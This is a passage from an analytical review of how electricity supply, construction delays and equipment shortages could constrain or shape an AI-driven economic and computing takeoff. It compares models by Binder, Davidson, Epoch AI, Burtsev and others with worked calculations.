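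The table counts each element once, but the system lasts only a year. Even if the economy stopped growing at 18 terawatts, it would have to build a new set of panels every year. That would take only about 3% of the energy the system produces. Caesium is a bigger problem, because known reserves would last about three years unless people recycled the old film. Replacement would also require 16 million tonnes of copper a year, about 70% of current world production.

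### What the growth rates assume

Binder's model starts with full automation, but Binder argues that partial automation would not change much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This is Davidson's factor of 1/(1 − x) with x at 95%. The argument holds only if people can learn the remaining task and move to where it is needed, which might take years for a task such as repairing high-voltage lines.

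Growing at the maximum rate also requires that people consume nothing. An economy that reinvested half its output would double in about 20 months instead of under 11. Binder expects reinvestment to be high because countries and companies that saved less would fall behind. If two equal countries could each grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one saved everything while the other saved half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. That is a reason to expect some countries to save a lot, but it doesn't show that any would save nearly everything.

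The redesigned power system depends on technology that isn't yet in use at scale. Solar cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, so 25% is plausible. But they would have to last a year outdoors under a protective coating only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. One of the catalysts in the batteries has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. A simpler catalyst would reduce the share of electricity the batteries return only slightly, from 55% to about 50%.

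Permits could slow growth far more than any of these technical problems. Binder assumes that AI removes regulatory delays entirely, and he leaves out waiting lists for equipment such as turbines because they reflect demand rather than manufacturing time. In his model, a power system using the 1,000 km design with storage could grow at 20 a year, doubling every 13 days. If new equipment had to wait a year for permission to operate, the formula for delays implies that growth would fall to 2.2 a year and the doubling time would rise to nearly four months. With a wait of five years, the average for new American power plants seeking a grid connection, the system would take a year to double. Builders could reduce the delay by applying before they made the equipment, but they would then be applying to install many times more power than already existed.

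Binder agrees that regulation would slow the deployment of robots but doubts that regulation could prevent it, because any state or country that refused them would lose out to its neighbours. This argument concerns whether rapid growth would eventually happen somewhere, and has little bearing on the first few years, when delays would matter most to a takeoff.

The model does not estimate how likely any of its assumptions are. A forum post sharing an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) likewise argues that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

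### Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion

A year before Binder's series, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reached a similar growth rate with much simpler methods in *The industrial explosion*. They expect physical growth to begin after AI has sped up its own research, and to pass through three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots, doubling in number about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might double in days or weeks.

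The estimate of a yearly doubling comes from two methods. The first uses American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its equipment and buildings, so reproducing them would take about two years. Running factories day and night and having AI manage them might shorten that to a year or less. The second uses a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, which pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would lengthen this to a year or two, but cheap AI labour would shorten it again to about a year.

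The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar's first method is a one-industry version of his calculation, and they credit him and a colleague with suggesting it. They give their second method less weight. Both studies also leave out consumption at first. One author acknowledged in the comments that doublings would take five times as long if people kept consuming 80% of output.

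Neither of their methods treats energy separately. Both include its cost in the value that factories produce, much as Davidson's earlier model includes it in the price of computing. Energy appears on its own only as the final limit on the number of robots. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, there could be about 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots made by 2025, but the authors expect robots to become much faster to build as producers gain experience.

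A reader objected in the comments that energy would limit growth much sooner. According to published studies, solar panels take one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year, however good its robots were. Wind turbines take about half a year. The reader expected each copy to take years once the factory itself and enough storage for cloudy weather were included.

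Binder's model supports this objection for today's panels. Its solar economy takes 17 months to double, mainly because of electricity. But another commenter replied that no law of physics requires a payback time of a year. Duckweed, a small water plant that also lives on sunlight, can double in a day or two. Fusion might also do better than solar power if AI could make it work.

The objector mostly agreed, but expected fragility to limit how short the payback time could get. Panels can't become much more efficient, so a shorter payback time has to come from using less material, and a panel that can't survive a windstorm is useless. Binder's design does use less material, but it includes 11 grams of steel staples per square metre to hold the film down in the wind. The staples account for only about 3% of the energy used to make the panel, so adding more would take little extra energy.

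Ordinary wear would barely slow growth, even if the film lasted only three months, because in a system that doubles every 13 days, fewer than 1% of the panels are older than that. Storms are a greater risk because they can destroy new panels as easily as old ones. How often they would do so depends on how well a film a tenth of a millimetre thick withstands wind and hail, which no one has tested over thousands of square kilometres.

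## Energy-system models in which AI growth is an assumption

Energy modellers usually start with a detailed model of fuels, grids and electricity prices, then add AI as a new source of electricity demand. AI's growth is an input or follows from other inputs, such as income. Binder works out how fast AI could build power stations, whereas AI in these models only uses electricity and never speeds up research or construction. The models can therefore estimate how a given amount of AI would affect power supply, prices and emissions, but not how long a takeoff would last.

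### An AI sector in the Global Change Analysis Model

The Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM) divides the world into 32 regions and finds the prices at which the supply of each kind of energy matches demand. Its standard version has industries such as steel, cement and aluminium, but no AI. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI computing sector for the United States. Its electricity use is

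electricity = computing × energy per FLOP

where energy per FLOP includes cooling, networking and other overheads. The amount of computing comes from the equation that GCAM uses for industry in general. In JGCRI's *Documentation for GCAM*, the equation has this form:

demand = previous demand × (income ratio)^α × (price ratio)^β × population ratio

Each ratio compares one period with the period before, and income means GDP per person. Kim and colleagues set the income elasticity, α, at 2.5 and the price elasticity, β, at −0.7. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year while price and population stay the same, demand for computing grows by 3.8% a year and doubles in about 19 years.

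In the baseline scenario, energy per FLOP never falls. American AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly 10% of the country's electricity. The 2050 figure is an average of 95 GW, about the capacity Ostrovsky thinks American AI could need by the end of this decade.

(The FLOP in this model are best read as an index. The baseline implies about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, roughly a ninetieth of the figure for an H100 with overheads. All American AI would then perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, a tenth of the single training run that Epoch AI thought feasible that year. The electricity figures are more reliable, because Kim and colleagues doubled their estimate of energy per FLOP to match observed consumption.)

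### When efficiency outpaces demand

Kim and colleagues also ran two scenarios in which chips improve. In the Rapid scenario, computing per joule doubles every 2.34 years until 2035. In the Slow scenario, it rises by 180% a decade, or about 11% a year. Electricity use falls whenever efficiency grows faster than computing. With a constant price and population, that means

income elasticity × income growth < efficiency growth

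If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, demand grows faster than efficiency in the Slow scenario only when the elasticity is above about 7. In the Rapid scenario, the threshold is about 20, at least until 2035. Once efficiency stops improving, any growth in income raises electricity use. In the full model, too, demand outpaces efficiency at moderate elasticities in the Slow scenario and only at very high ones in the Rapid scenario.

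Kim and colleagues consider the electricity use in the Rapid scenario implausibly low and treat it as a stress test. The scenario's efficiency gains of about 34% a year are plausible, since leading chips have achieved 40%, but its demand growth is implausibly slow. Sales of AI computing have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and income growth of 1.5% could explain that only if the income elasticity of demand were about 60. Developers are buying chips because they expect AI to improve and earn more, but the demand equation has no term for either.

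Changing the price elasticity to −0.2 or −1.2 changed electricity demand by no more than 5%, so Kim and colleagues infer that price-based policies would have limited effect. But under the demand equation, a 5% change means the price of computing had moved by only about 10%, so the test shows little about large price changes. Their conclusion probably still holds for electricity prices, because if electricity is a tenth of the cost of computing, doubling its price raises that cost by 10% and reduces demand by about 6%.

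Raising the income elasticity to 3.5 has a much larger effect. Kim and colleagues report that it can increase mid-century electricity demand by about 150%. That is hard to derive from the equation, in which raising the elasticity by one point multiplies demand by the ratio of income to its starting level. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, that ratio is only 1.56 after 30 years, so demand would be 56% higher. The figure may mean that demand reaches 150% of the baseline, which would fit the equation.

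Efficiency can also raise demand by making AI cheaper to use. According to MIT Sloan, this is why even a fourfold fall in AI's energy intensity hardly reduces warming in the climate simulator En-ROADS.

Kim and colleagues relate their results to a "post-AGI" economy, but the AI sector in their model doesn't make the economy grow faster. Until version 7, GCAM took GDP as an input. JGCRI's *GCAM v8.2 Documentation* describes a newer economic module in which energy costs affect GDP, though labour productivity growth is still an input.

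A user could enter a faster growth rate by hand. At GATE's default of 23% a year, AI computing would grow by 68% a year under the demand equation, and electricity use would rise by about 25% a year even with the Rapid gains. GCAM could then estimate which power plants would supply that electricity and at what price. This would be a useful test of a takeoff forecast, but Kim and colleagues did not run the test, and they left local grid constraints for future work.

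### The IMF's general-equilibrium study

*Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, covers a shorter period, up to 2030. It uses a general-equilibrium model, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market at once. The model has 25 regions, 36 sectors and eight ways of generating electricity. It also includes the grid, so any new generation requires more transmission and distribution.

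They took their forecasts of data-centre demand from McKinsey and JP Morgan, in which demand grows 22% a year in the United States, 13% in Europe and 10% in China. The US forecast rises from 178 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 606 in 2030, close to the 649 that Smith and colleagues later forecast.

A takeoff model would calculate how much electricity a given advance in AI requires. Bogmans and colleagues worked in the other direction. They looked for the rise in the productivity of the information technology sector that would make the sector use as much electricity as the forecasts predict. They also assumed that electricity's share of the sector's costs in the United States would rise from 1% in 2017 to 4% in 2030. (Specialised data-centre companies already spend 13–15% of their costs on electricity.)

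The study compares a baseline without the productivity boost from AI with two AI scenarios, one under current energy policies and one with subsidies for solar and wind power. It then repeats the AI scenarios with two constraints. One limits solar and wind growth to its average over the previous five years. The other keeps grid investment at its baseline level, as if nobody expanded the grid to serve AI. Nuclear and hydroelectric output can't exceed the baseline in any scenario.

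These are the results for 2030 under current policies, compared with the baseline:

| | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | +8% | +3% | +2% |
| Electricity price, no constraints | +0.9% | +0.45% | +0.35% |
| Electricity price, both constraints | +8.6% | +3.6% | +5.3% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions, no constraints | +5.5% | +3.7% | +1.2% |

(The American supply figure looks odd. Bogmans and colleagues give the increase as 525 terawatt-hours, about 13% of what the country generated in 2023. For that to be 8%, baseline generation would have to grow by roughly half by 2030.)

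Global emissions in 2030 are 1.2% higher. The extra emissions from 2025 to 2030 total 1.7 billion tonnes, or 1.3 billion with the subsidies. At $39 a tonne, the damage would cost $51 billion to $66 billion, less than 2% of what AI adds to world output over those years.

Limits on grid expansion matter more than the limit on solar and wind. If the grid can't expand, the AI sector gets its electricity by outbidding other users. Annual growth in American energy-intensive manufacturing falls by 0.3 percentage points, and annual GDP growth by 0.1 points. The effect on AI developers is small because they spend far more on chips than on power. An 8.6% increase in the price of electricity raises the combined cost of chips and power by less than 1%.

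This supports treating energy as a cost rather than a cap, but only for growth of about 22% a year. The power needs of new AI chips have been growing about 80% a year. The model also requires all new power plants to connect to the grid, so it leaves out the on-site gas plants that developers are now building. Demand could therefore be higher than the study assumes, and developers could avoid the grid more easily.

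The economic effects in the IMF's *Power Hungry* (2025) are also far smaller than in takeoff models. AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to world GDP growth. According to the online annex, about 65% of this gain comes from the technology sector's own output and the rest from other sectors. None of this gain leads to better AI. The paper warns that slow expansion of the power supply could restrain the AI industry, but it does not estimate by how much.

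### A climate model with AI investment but no power sector

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) do let AI affect growth. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, they extend DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate, so that a planner chooses how much to invest in AI each period. AI raises productivity, which leaves more output to invest in AI. As in Davidson's research equations, ideas become harder to find.

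The growth rates still depend on history because Ye and colleagues chose the model's parameters so that AI would resemble either earlier information technology or an industrial revolution. Growth in GDP per person settles at 2.1% a year in the first case and reaches 4.1% by 2100 in the second, compared with 1.8% without AI. Because the model assumes this resemblance, these rates are not evidence against a faster takeoff.

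DICE has no energy sector. Ye and colleagues instead assigned carbon emissions to each dollar of AI capital, so AI growth raises emissions but is never limited by electricity supply. If climate policy stays weak, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the slower case and 0.8°C in the faster one. The damage from this warming lowers the return on AI investment, so the planner invests less. This restrains growth over decades and does not depend on how fast power stations can be built.

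### How long until growth reaches a physical limit?

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, ask a simpler question. If energy use keeps growing at a constant rate, when does it reach a given limit? Suppose present use is D₀ and grows at a rate r, compounding continuously. After t years it is

D = D₀ × e^(rt)

Setting D equal to the limit and taking logarithms gives

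t = ln(limit ÷ D₀) ÷ r

The Earth receives about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). If energy use is limited to that amount, the limit is about 8,650 times the 633 exajoules the world now uses each year. The natural logarithm of 8,650 is 9.07, so at 3% growth, roughly the recent rate for electricity, energy use reaches the limit in 9.07 ÷ 0.03 = 302 years. At 15%, the rate Nachtrieb and Smith give for AI over the past five years, it takes 9.07 ÷ 0.15 = 60 years.

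Because the formula uses the logarithm of the limit, a much larger resource adds little time. Doubling the limit adds 23 years at 3% growth and less than five at 15%. The sun's entire output is 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but at 15% growth, energy use would reach the higher limit only 143 years after the lower one.

For a stock of fuel, what counts is total consumption over the years. If the stock is R, it runs out when

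t = ln(r × R ÷ D₀ + 1) ÷ r

Nachtrieb and Smith apply this to deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors might one day burn. At today's rate of energy use, the oceans' deuterium would last 25 billion years. With growth, the limits arrive much sooner:

| Limit | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil, gas and uranium run out | 115 | 34 |
| Energy use equals the sunlight reaching the Earth | 302 | 60 |
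| Waste heat boils the Earth's surface water | 333 | 67 |
| Deuterium in the oceans runs out | 681 | 147 |
| Energy use equals the sun's entire output | 1,019 | 204 |

The oceans hold about 24 million times as much energy in deuterium as the ground holds in the other four fuels, but at 15% growth the deuterium lasts just over four times as long.

Errors in the limits matter little for the same reason. The 67-year estimate for boiling starts from about 255 kelvin, the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual surface temperature of about 288 kelvin shortens the estimate to 62 years. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) objects that people could not survive until the water boiled. Growth of 15% would reach GATE's ceiling, which allows much less heat, after 29 years.

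Nachtrieb and Smith apply the 15% annual growth rate to all the energy the world uses, although it describes data centres, which use only about 1.5 exajoules a year. Data centres growing at that rate from that level would need about 40 years to match the world's present energy use, and about 100 to use as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. In their fuller simulation, AI's energy use grows by 15% a year and other uses by 2%. Solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and the deuterium runs out in 2200.

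These dates are not evidence that growth will last that long. The formula assumes a constant growth rate and leaves out anything that could change it, such as the price of electricity or the time it takes to build a power station. At 15% growth, in the last year before energy use matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, the world would have to add supply equal to more than 1,000 times its current energy use. The simulation includes orders and construction, but its growth rates are also fixed inputs. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow AI first, including higher electricity prices and a shortage of training data.

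Whether the energy supply can grow by 15% a year depends on the speed of construction. Binder's solar economy, which uses today's panels, can grow by up to 0.48 a year, so 15% is well within reach if machines do all the work and nearly all output goes into expansion. With human workers, ordinary consumption and five-year waits for grid connections, 15% growth may not be possible even for a decade.

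## What a power limit changes in a compute-centric takeoff

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) is useful for comparing the other takeoff models because a power limit can take effect at any stage in its model. It separates the capability that AI research has reached from the capability that the available chips and power can run. Depending on how much spare capacity exists, the limit never matters, delays only superintelligence, or also delays AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which Burtsev means broad competence across economically or scientifically relevant tasks).

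| Model | How energy enters | Does supply respond to AI progress? | When the limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | In the price of computing | The model assumes power for every chip | Never |
| Epoch AI, 2024 forecast | As a cap on training runs | No | Around 2030, with no takeoff in the model |
| Epoch AI, since late 2025 | As a cost and a delay of months | To spending, not to AI progress | Probably not before 2030 |
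| GATE | As a planetary ceiling; costs of fast expansion are a partial stand-in for power | No | Ceiling: after full automation. Costs: throughout |
| Forethought's software models | Through a fixed supply of computing | No | From the start, if software needs more computing |
| AI Futures Model | Through an outside forecast of computing | No | Only if the user lowers the forecast |
| Binder | As a product that takes energy to build | Yes, machines build power stations | After full automation |
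| Kim and colleagues; Bogmans and colleagues | As detailed supply and prices | To demand, not to AI progress | No takeoff in the models |
| Burtsev | As a cap on the AI that people can run | No | Never, during takeoff or before AGI |

Binder's model is the only one in which AI can expand the energy supply, and it starts at full automation, the point where Davidson's takeoff ends. None of the models includes power station construction during the takeoff itself, when AI does a growing share of research but people still do the construction.

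### Adding power to Davidson's equation

In Davidson's central equation, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent together determine physical computing, so a power limit can enter his model as a single condition:

growth in physical computing ≤ growth in power + growth in FLOP per joule

The condition follows from the identity linking electricity to computation, if run length, precision and utilisation stay constant. The calculations below illustrate what it implies. They are not results from Davidson's model.

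The first set of growth rates comes mainly from Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, in which each year chips became 1.28 times as efficient and the power available to AI grew by 47%. *The industrial explosion* reports that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, so the illustration uses one doubling a year. The second set uses more recent rates. All growth rates are in orders of magnitude a year. The gap is 4 orders of magnitude, which is Davidson's best guess.

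| | 2024 rates | 2024 rates, power frozen | Current rates | Current rates, power frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| FLOP per joule | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Power for AI | 0.17 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Years to cross the gap | 7 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Yearly software improvement needed for a 3-year takeoff | 11-fold | 17-fold | 8-fold | 15-fold |

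At the 2024 rates, crossing the gap takes about seven years, or about ten if power stops growing. Davidson's simple calculation, with no power limit and no help from automation, gives eight years. The seven-year estimate is shorter despite the power limit only because software doubles every year in that calculation, compared with every 2.2 years in Davidson's.

The power limit barely binds in Davidson's calculation. He expected worldwide spending on computing and FLOP per dollar to grow by a combined 0.21 orders of magnitude a year at first, and the limit allows 0.28. If power were frozen, however, effective compute would grow by only 0.24 orders of magnitude a year under his slower rate of software progress, once the largest training run could no longer use a larger share of the world's chips. Three of his four orders of magnitude have to come from this kind of growth, which would take 12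 or 13 years.

A three-year takeoff needs much faster growth, of 1.33 orders of magnitude a year. If power and efficiency supply no more than 0.28, software has to supply about 1.06, which means improving about 11-fold every year. (Davidson's median takeoff of 2.9 years went with a smaller median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude. Crossing that gap in the same time would take a sevenfold improvement each year.)

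Improving 11-fold a year for three years would make software about 1,500 times better. In Davidson's research equation, the percentage growth rate of software is r times that of cumulative research. With his estimate of 1.25 for r, cumulative research would have to grow about 350-fold in three years. If it now grows by about 25% a year, annual research would have to average around 460 times its present level. But if software doubles every year on the same research growth, r is about 2.8, and 17 times the present level would be enough. Forethought's 32-fold ceiling on the speed of software progress would allow the 17-fold figure but not the 460-fold one. So even with the same power limit, whether a three-year takeoff is possible depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured well.

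### What changes at current growth rates

All three rates are now higher. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, software has been improving by about 0.40 orders of magnitude a year and energy efficiency by about 0.15. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year.

At these rates, developers would cross the gap in 4.7 years without help from automation. Freezing power would add about two and a half years. Power now accounts for more than a third of the growth in effective compute, up from less than 30% at the 2024 rates, so a power shortage would slow a takeoff that began today more than one at the 2024 rates.

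A three-year takeoff would still require software to improve nearly eightfold each year, compared with about 2.5-fold now. If software kept its present pace, the power used by the largest run would have to grow about sixfold a year to make up the difference. It would rise from the 400 to 650 MW that a frontier run probably needs today to roughly 90 to 150 GW after three years. That is about as much as Epoch AI thinks all American AI might need by 2030. A three-year takeoff across a gap that large therefore has to come mainly from software.

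### Moving chips into one run

A cap on the total power for AI doesn't immediately cap the largest training run, because a developer can take chips that already have electricity from other work. In 2023 Davidson estimated that the largest run's share of the world's computing could still rise by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, and he expected this room to shrink to 1 or 2 by 2030. A rise in this share accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude in his eight-year calculation.

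Such a move would also shorten the takeoffs in the table. If existing chips supplied one order of magnitude, the ten-year takeoff with frozen power would shrink to a little over seven years. A three-year takeoff at the 2024 rates would require software to improve about fivefold a year instead of 11-fold.

There is probably less room than that today. A frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it lasted, so that share could grow fourfold, or by 0.6 orders of magnitude, before reaching the 10% that Davidson considered a realistic maximum. Suppose the total power for AI stopped growing now. The computing used in the largest runs has been growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and better chips would supply 0.15 of that. Developers could stay on trend for about 13 months by raising the largest run's share by 0.55 orders of magnitude a year. A power shortage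 shorter than a year might therefore not reduce the size of the largest run.

If a power limit led a developer to move chips from other work to a training run, that other work would suffer. Ostrovsky notes that most research computing goes to experiments and to models that developers never release, so taking those chips would slow the software research that a fast takeoff depends on. Taking chips that serve customers would reduce the revenue that helps fund the next data centre. In Davidson's full model, AI systems doing software research also use up to about 20% of the world's computing after "wake up", and they would compete with the training run for the same electricity.

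Location also matters, because a developer with chips at 20 sites can combine them in one run only if the network between the sites is fast enough. A commenter on the forum post *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck* suggests that each site could instead run an existing model on hard problems, searching at length for good answers, and the developer could then train a new model on those answers. The sites would hardly need to communicate during the search. This would use otherwise stranded capacity, but it would add to effective compute only to the extent that the old model's answers improve the new one.

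### Power already on order when takeoff begins

A power station that takes two years to build supplies only one year of electricity to a three-year takeoff, even if the developer orders it on the first day. A moderate expansion planned in advance therefore adds more computing than an extreme one that starts with the takeoff. Suppose that power for AI would otherwise grow by 47% a year during a three-year takeoff. If developers responded to the takeoff by ordering enough power to triple supply in the third year, the computing available at the end would be 0.3 orders of magnitude higher. If they had instead ordered enough beforehand for supply to double every year, it would be 0.4 orders of magnitude higher.

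Developers have ordered a lot of power capacity in advance. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW in operation at Abilene, Texas, and projected that its American sites would exceed 9 GW by 2029. Six other sites were already under construction. A takeoff that began in 2027 could use much of this power even if no one had foreseen it.

Burtsev's model shows how much the starting point matters. He defines headroom as the computing that the available infrastructure supports when research reaches AGI, divided by the computing AGI needs. He then assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year, or by a factor of about 1.28. In one scenario, research takes nearly 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. His equations then imply these delays:

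| Headroom at AGI | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 2 | none | about 4 years |
| 0.75 | about 1 year | about 8 years |

A faster takeoff needs much more headroom because fast software progress leaves the power industry less time to catch up. In Burtsev's quickest scenario, research gets from AGI to superintelligence in under half a year if there is no physical limit. With the same growth in capacity, a headroom of 8 would delay superintelligence by nearly ten years, and avoiding any delay would take a headroom of about 90.

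Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, and the growth rate is low. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast attributed growth of 28% a year to better chips alone, so using that rate leaves out any new power supply. At the current combined rate for power and efficiency, 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, the delay would shrink from nearly ten years to about two. The model errs in the opposite direction by assuming that research continues at full speed even when there isn't enough computing power to run the AI it has produced. An AI that nobody can run can't help with research, so a real shortage would slow the feedback loop too.

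The model also gives a speed limit for feedback loops. Let R be the further progress that an improvement generates, relative to how much harder research has become, and let τ be the time it takes to go round the loop. However much research people and AI do, a gain from the loop can't grow faster than

ln(R) ÷ τ

If R is 2, a loop can double an initial gain each time it completes. One loop might take six months, while a loop that runs through new power stations might take two years. To matter in a short takeoff, the slower loop would need a far larger R or much faster construction.

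AI might speed up construction, but probably not early enough. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI will automate cognitive tasks before physical ones. Robots that can build power stations would then arrive near the end of Davidson's takeoff or after it. Even in Binder's fully automated economy, the first doubling of utility output takes about four years with realistic delays.

A short takeoff would therefore depend on power that people can obtain without building much. Epoch AI's figure of 76 GW of spare grid capacity comes from a study and assumes that data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, at times of peak demand. The cut would be spread over about 85 hours a year, and for most of them the data centres would keep running at reduced power. The same study estimates that a 1% cut would free 126 GW. Epoch AI warns that the estimates may be too optimistic, since nobody has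 tried such cuts on this scale. In 2024 it had pointed to coal as another possible reserve, because American coal plants were running at about half their capacity, down from around 70% in 2008.

On-site gas can also be quick. According to Ostrovsky, xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Seven such projects would supply about a gigawatt, but they would need turbines that already exist.

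Some of the remaining delays are legal, and a government that saw a takeoff under way could shorten them. Anthropic has proposed leasing federal land to data-centre developers, which would let them avoid state and local zoning. It has also proposed a single environmental review for many projects, though neither measure would increase the supply of electrical transformers.

### Would energy slow a takeoff?

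The strongest published evidence that power would constrain a takeoff is that money has not removed the waits for equipment. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, reports that American spending on data-centre construction reached $49.5 billion through April 2026, nearly four times the pace of a year earlier. Yet developers had already delayed or cancelled nearly half of the 12 GW planned for 2026. The wait for a transformer was 24 to 30 months before the AI build-out and is now four or five years. AEP Ohio, a utility, has stopped connecting new data centres because its grid can't carry the load. China makes more transformers and switchgear than any other country, so American developers can't easily solve the equipment shortage at home.

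Burtsev argues that slow construction can slow a takeoff. Physical infrastructure grows only as fast as it can be built, so it can fall behind software long before computing reaches any fundamental limit. If a takeoff needs much more computing than developers have installed or ordered, and an electrical transformer takes longer to arrive than the takeoff would last, the shortage determines how fast the takeoff proceeds.

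The best opposing case is Epoch AI's argument that power shortages will add months, not years, to construction times because developers can afford faster alternatives. Epoch AI tested this argument against a need for 100 GW, which several sources could help supply. Solar installation at the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year would add 200 GW in five years, although Epoch AI counts that as only 40 GW for data centres, since they run day and night. Grid planners would rely on only about 80 GW from 100 GW of new gas plants at times of peak demand. A report that Epoch AI cites estimates that off-grid solar with some gas backup could supply more than 1,000 GW in the American Southwest, and that a large project would take about two years. The panels for 2 GW of solar would cover an area the size of Manhattan, and such projects would need some way to keep running at night, but Epoch AI doesn't consider either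 problem insurmountable.

For the present build-out, the evidence favours Epoch AI. Suppose the United States began 2026 with 18 GW of AI capacity, the 12 GW due to open that year was all for AI, and half of it was delayed beyond the year's end. Capacity would then grow by a third instead of two thirds, reducing that year's growth in computing by about 0.1 orders of magnitude. At current growth rates, developers would make up the loss in about six weeks. If half of each year's planned growth were similarly delayed, the 4.7-year takeoff would take about 5.3 years.

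Epoch AI's argument that energy won't limit AI covers ordinary growth in the United States up to 2030. It doesn't extend to a three-year takeoff in which software improves no faster than now, because that would require around 100 GW for a single training run. Forethought's work on a software explosion gives a different reason to think energy wouldn't limit a takeoff. If better algorithms alone can produce one, developers need little power beyond what their chips already use.

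The two sides therefore disagree about how much more physical computing a takeoff needs after accounting for better software. In Burtsev's illustration, going from AGI to superintelligence takes 100 times as much, whereas a software explosion requires no increase. How long it takes to get an electrical transformer matters a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, put this disagreement into an equation. Let I be the capability of AI, and suppose it grows at a rate of

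a × Iᵖ

The exponent p measures the strength of feedback. As in Forethought's software equations, capability reaches infinity in a finite time if p is greater than one, but not if p is one or less and a stays bounded. Part of p comes from AI improving its own algorithms, and the rest from AI attracting more computing, data and energy. A cap on all three resources removes the second part. Suppose algorithms contribute 0.9 and resources 0.4. The cap then lowers p from 1.3 to 0.9, so capability no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. If algorithms alone contribute more than one, it still does, even on a fixed supply of power.

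Jafari and colleagues also derive a stricter limit from physics. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so a fixed power supply restricts how many bits a computer can erase each second. If there is a maximum amount each bit can add to capability, even with the best algorithms, then better algorithms eventually stop helping. Nobody has measured that maximum, and today's chips use vastly more energy than the physical minimum, so we can infer little from this limit about the next few decades.

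Ruling out infinite capability in finite time also leaves a wide range of possible growth rates. When p is one, growth is exponential, and capability could double every century or every week, depending on a. A power cap could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and still allow a three-year takeoff.

At the growth rates used earlier, freezing power would lengthen the takeoff from 4.7 to 7.3 years if software kept improving at its present pace. But *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that software progress slows in proportion to compute growth. Freezing power would cut compute growth by two thirds, from 0.45 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. If software progress slowed by the same fraction, the takeoff would last about 14 years.

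If software can instead accelerate without more computing, a power limit matters less the faster software improves. With software improving nearly eightfold a year, freezing power would lengthen a three-year takeoff by about 11 months. If software improved 100-fold a year, the takeoff would last about 20 months, and freezing power would add less than three months.
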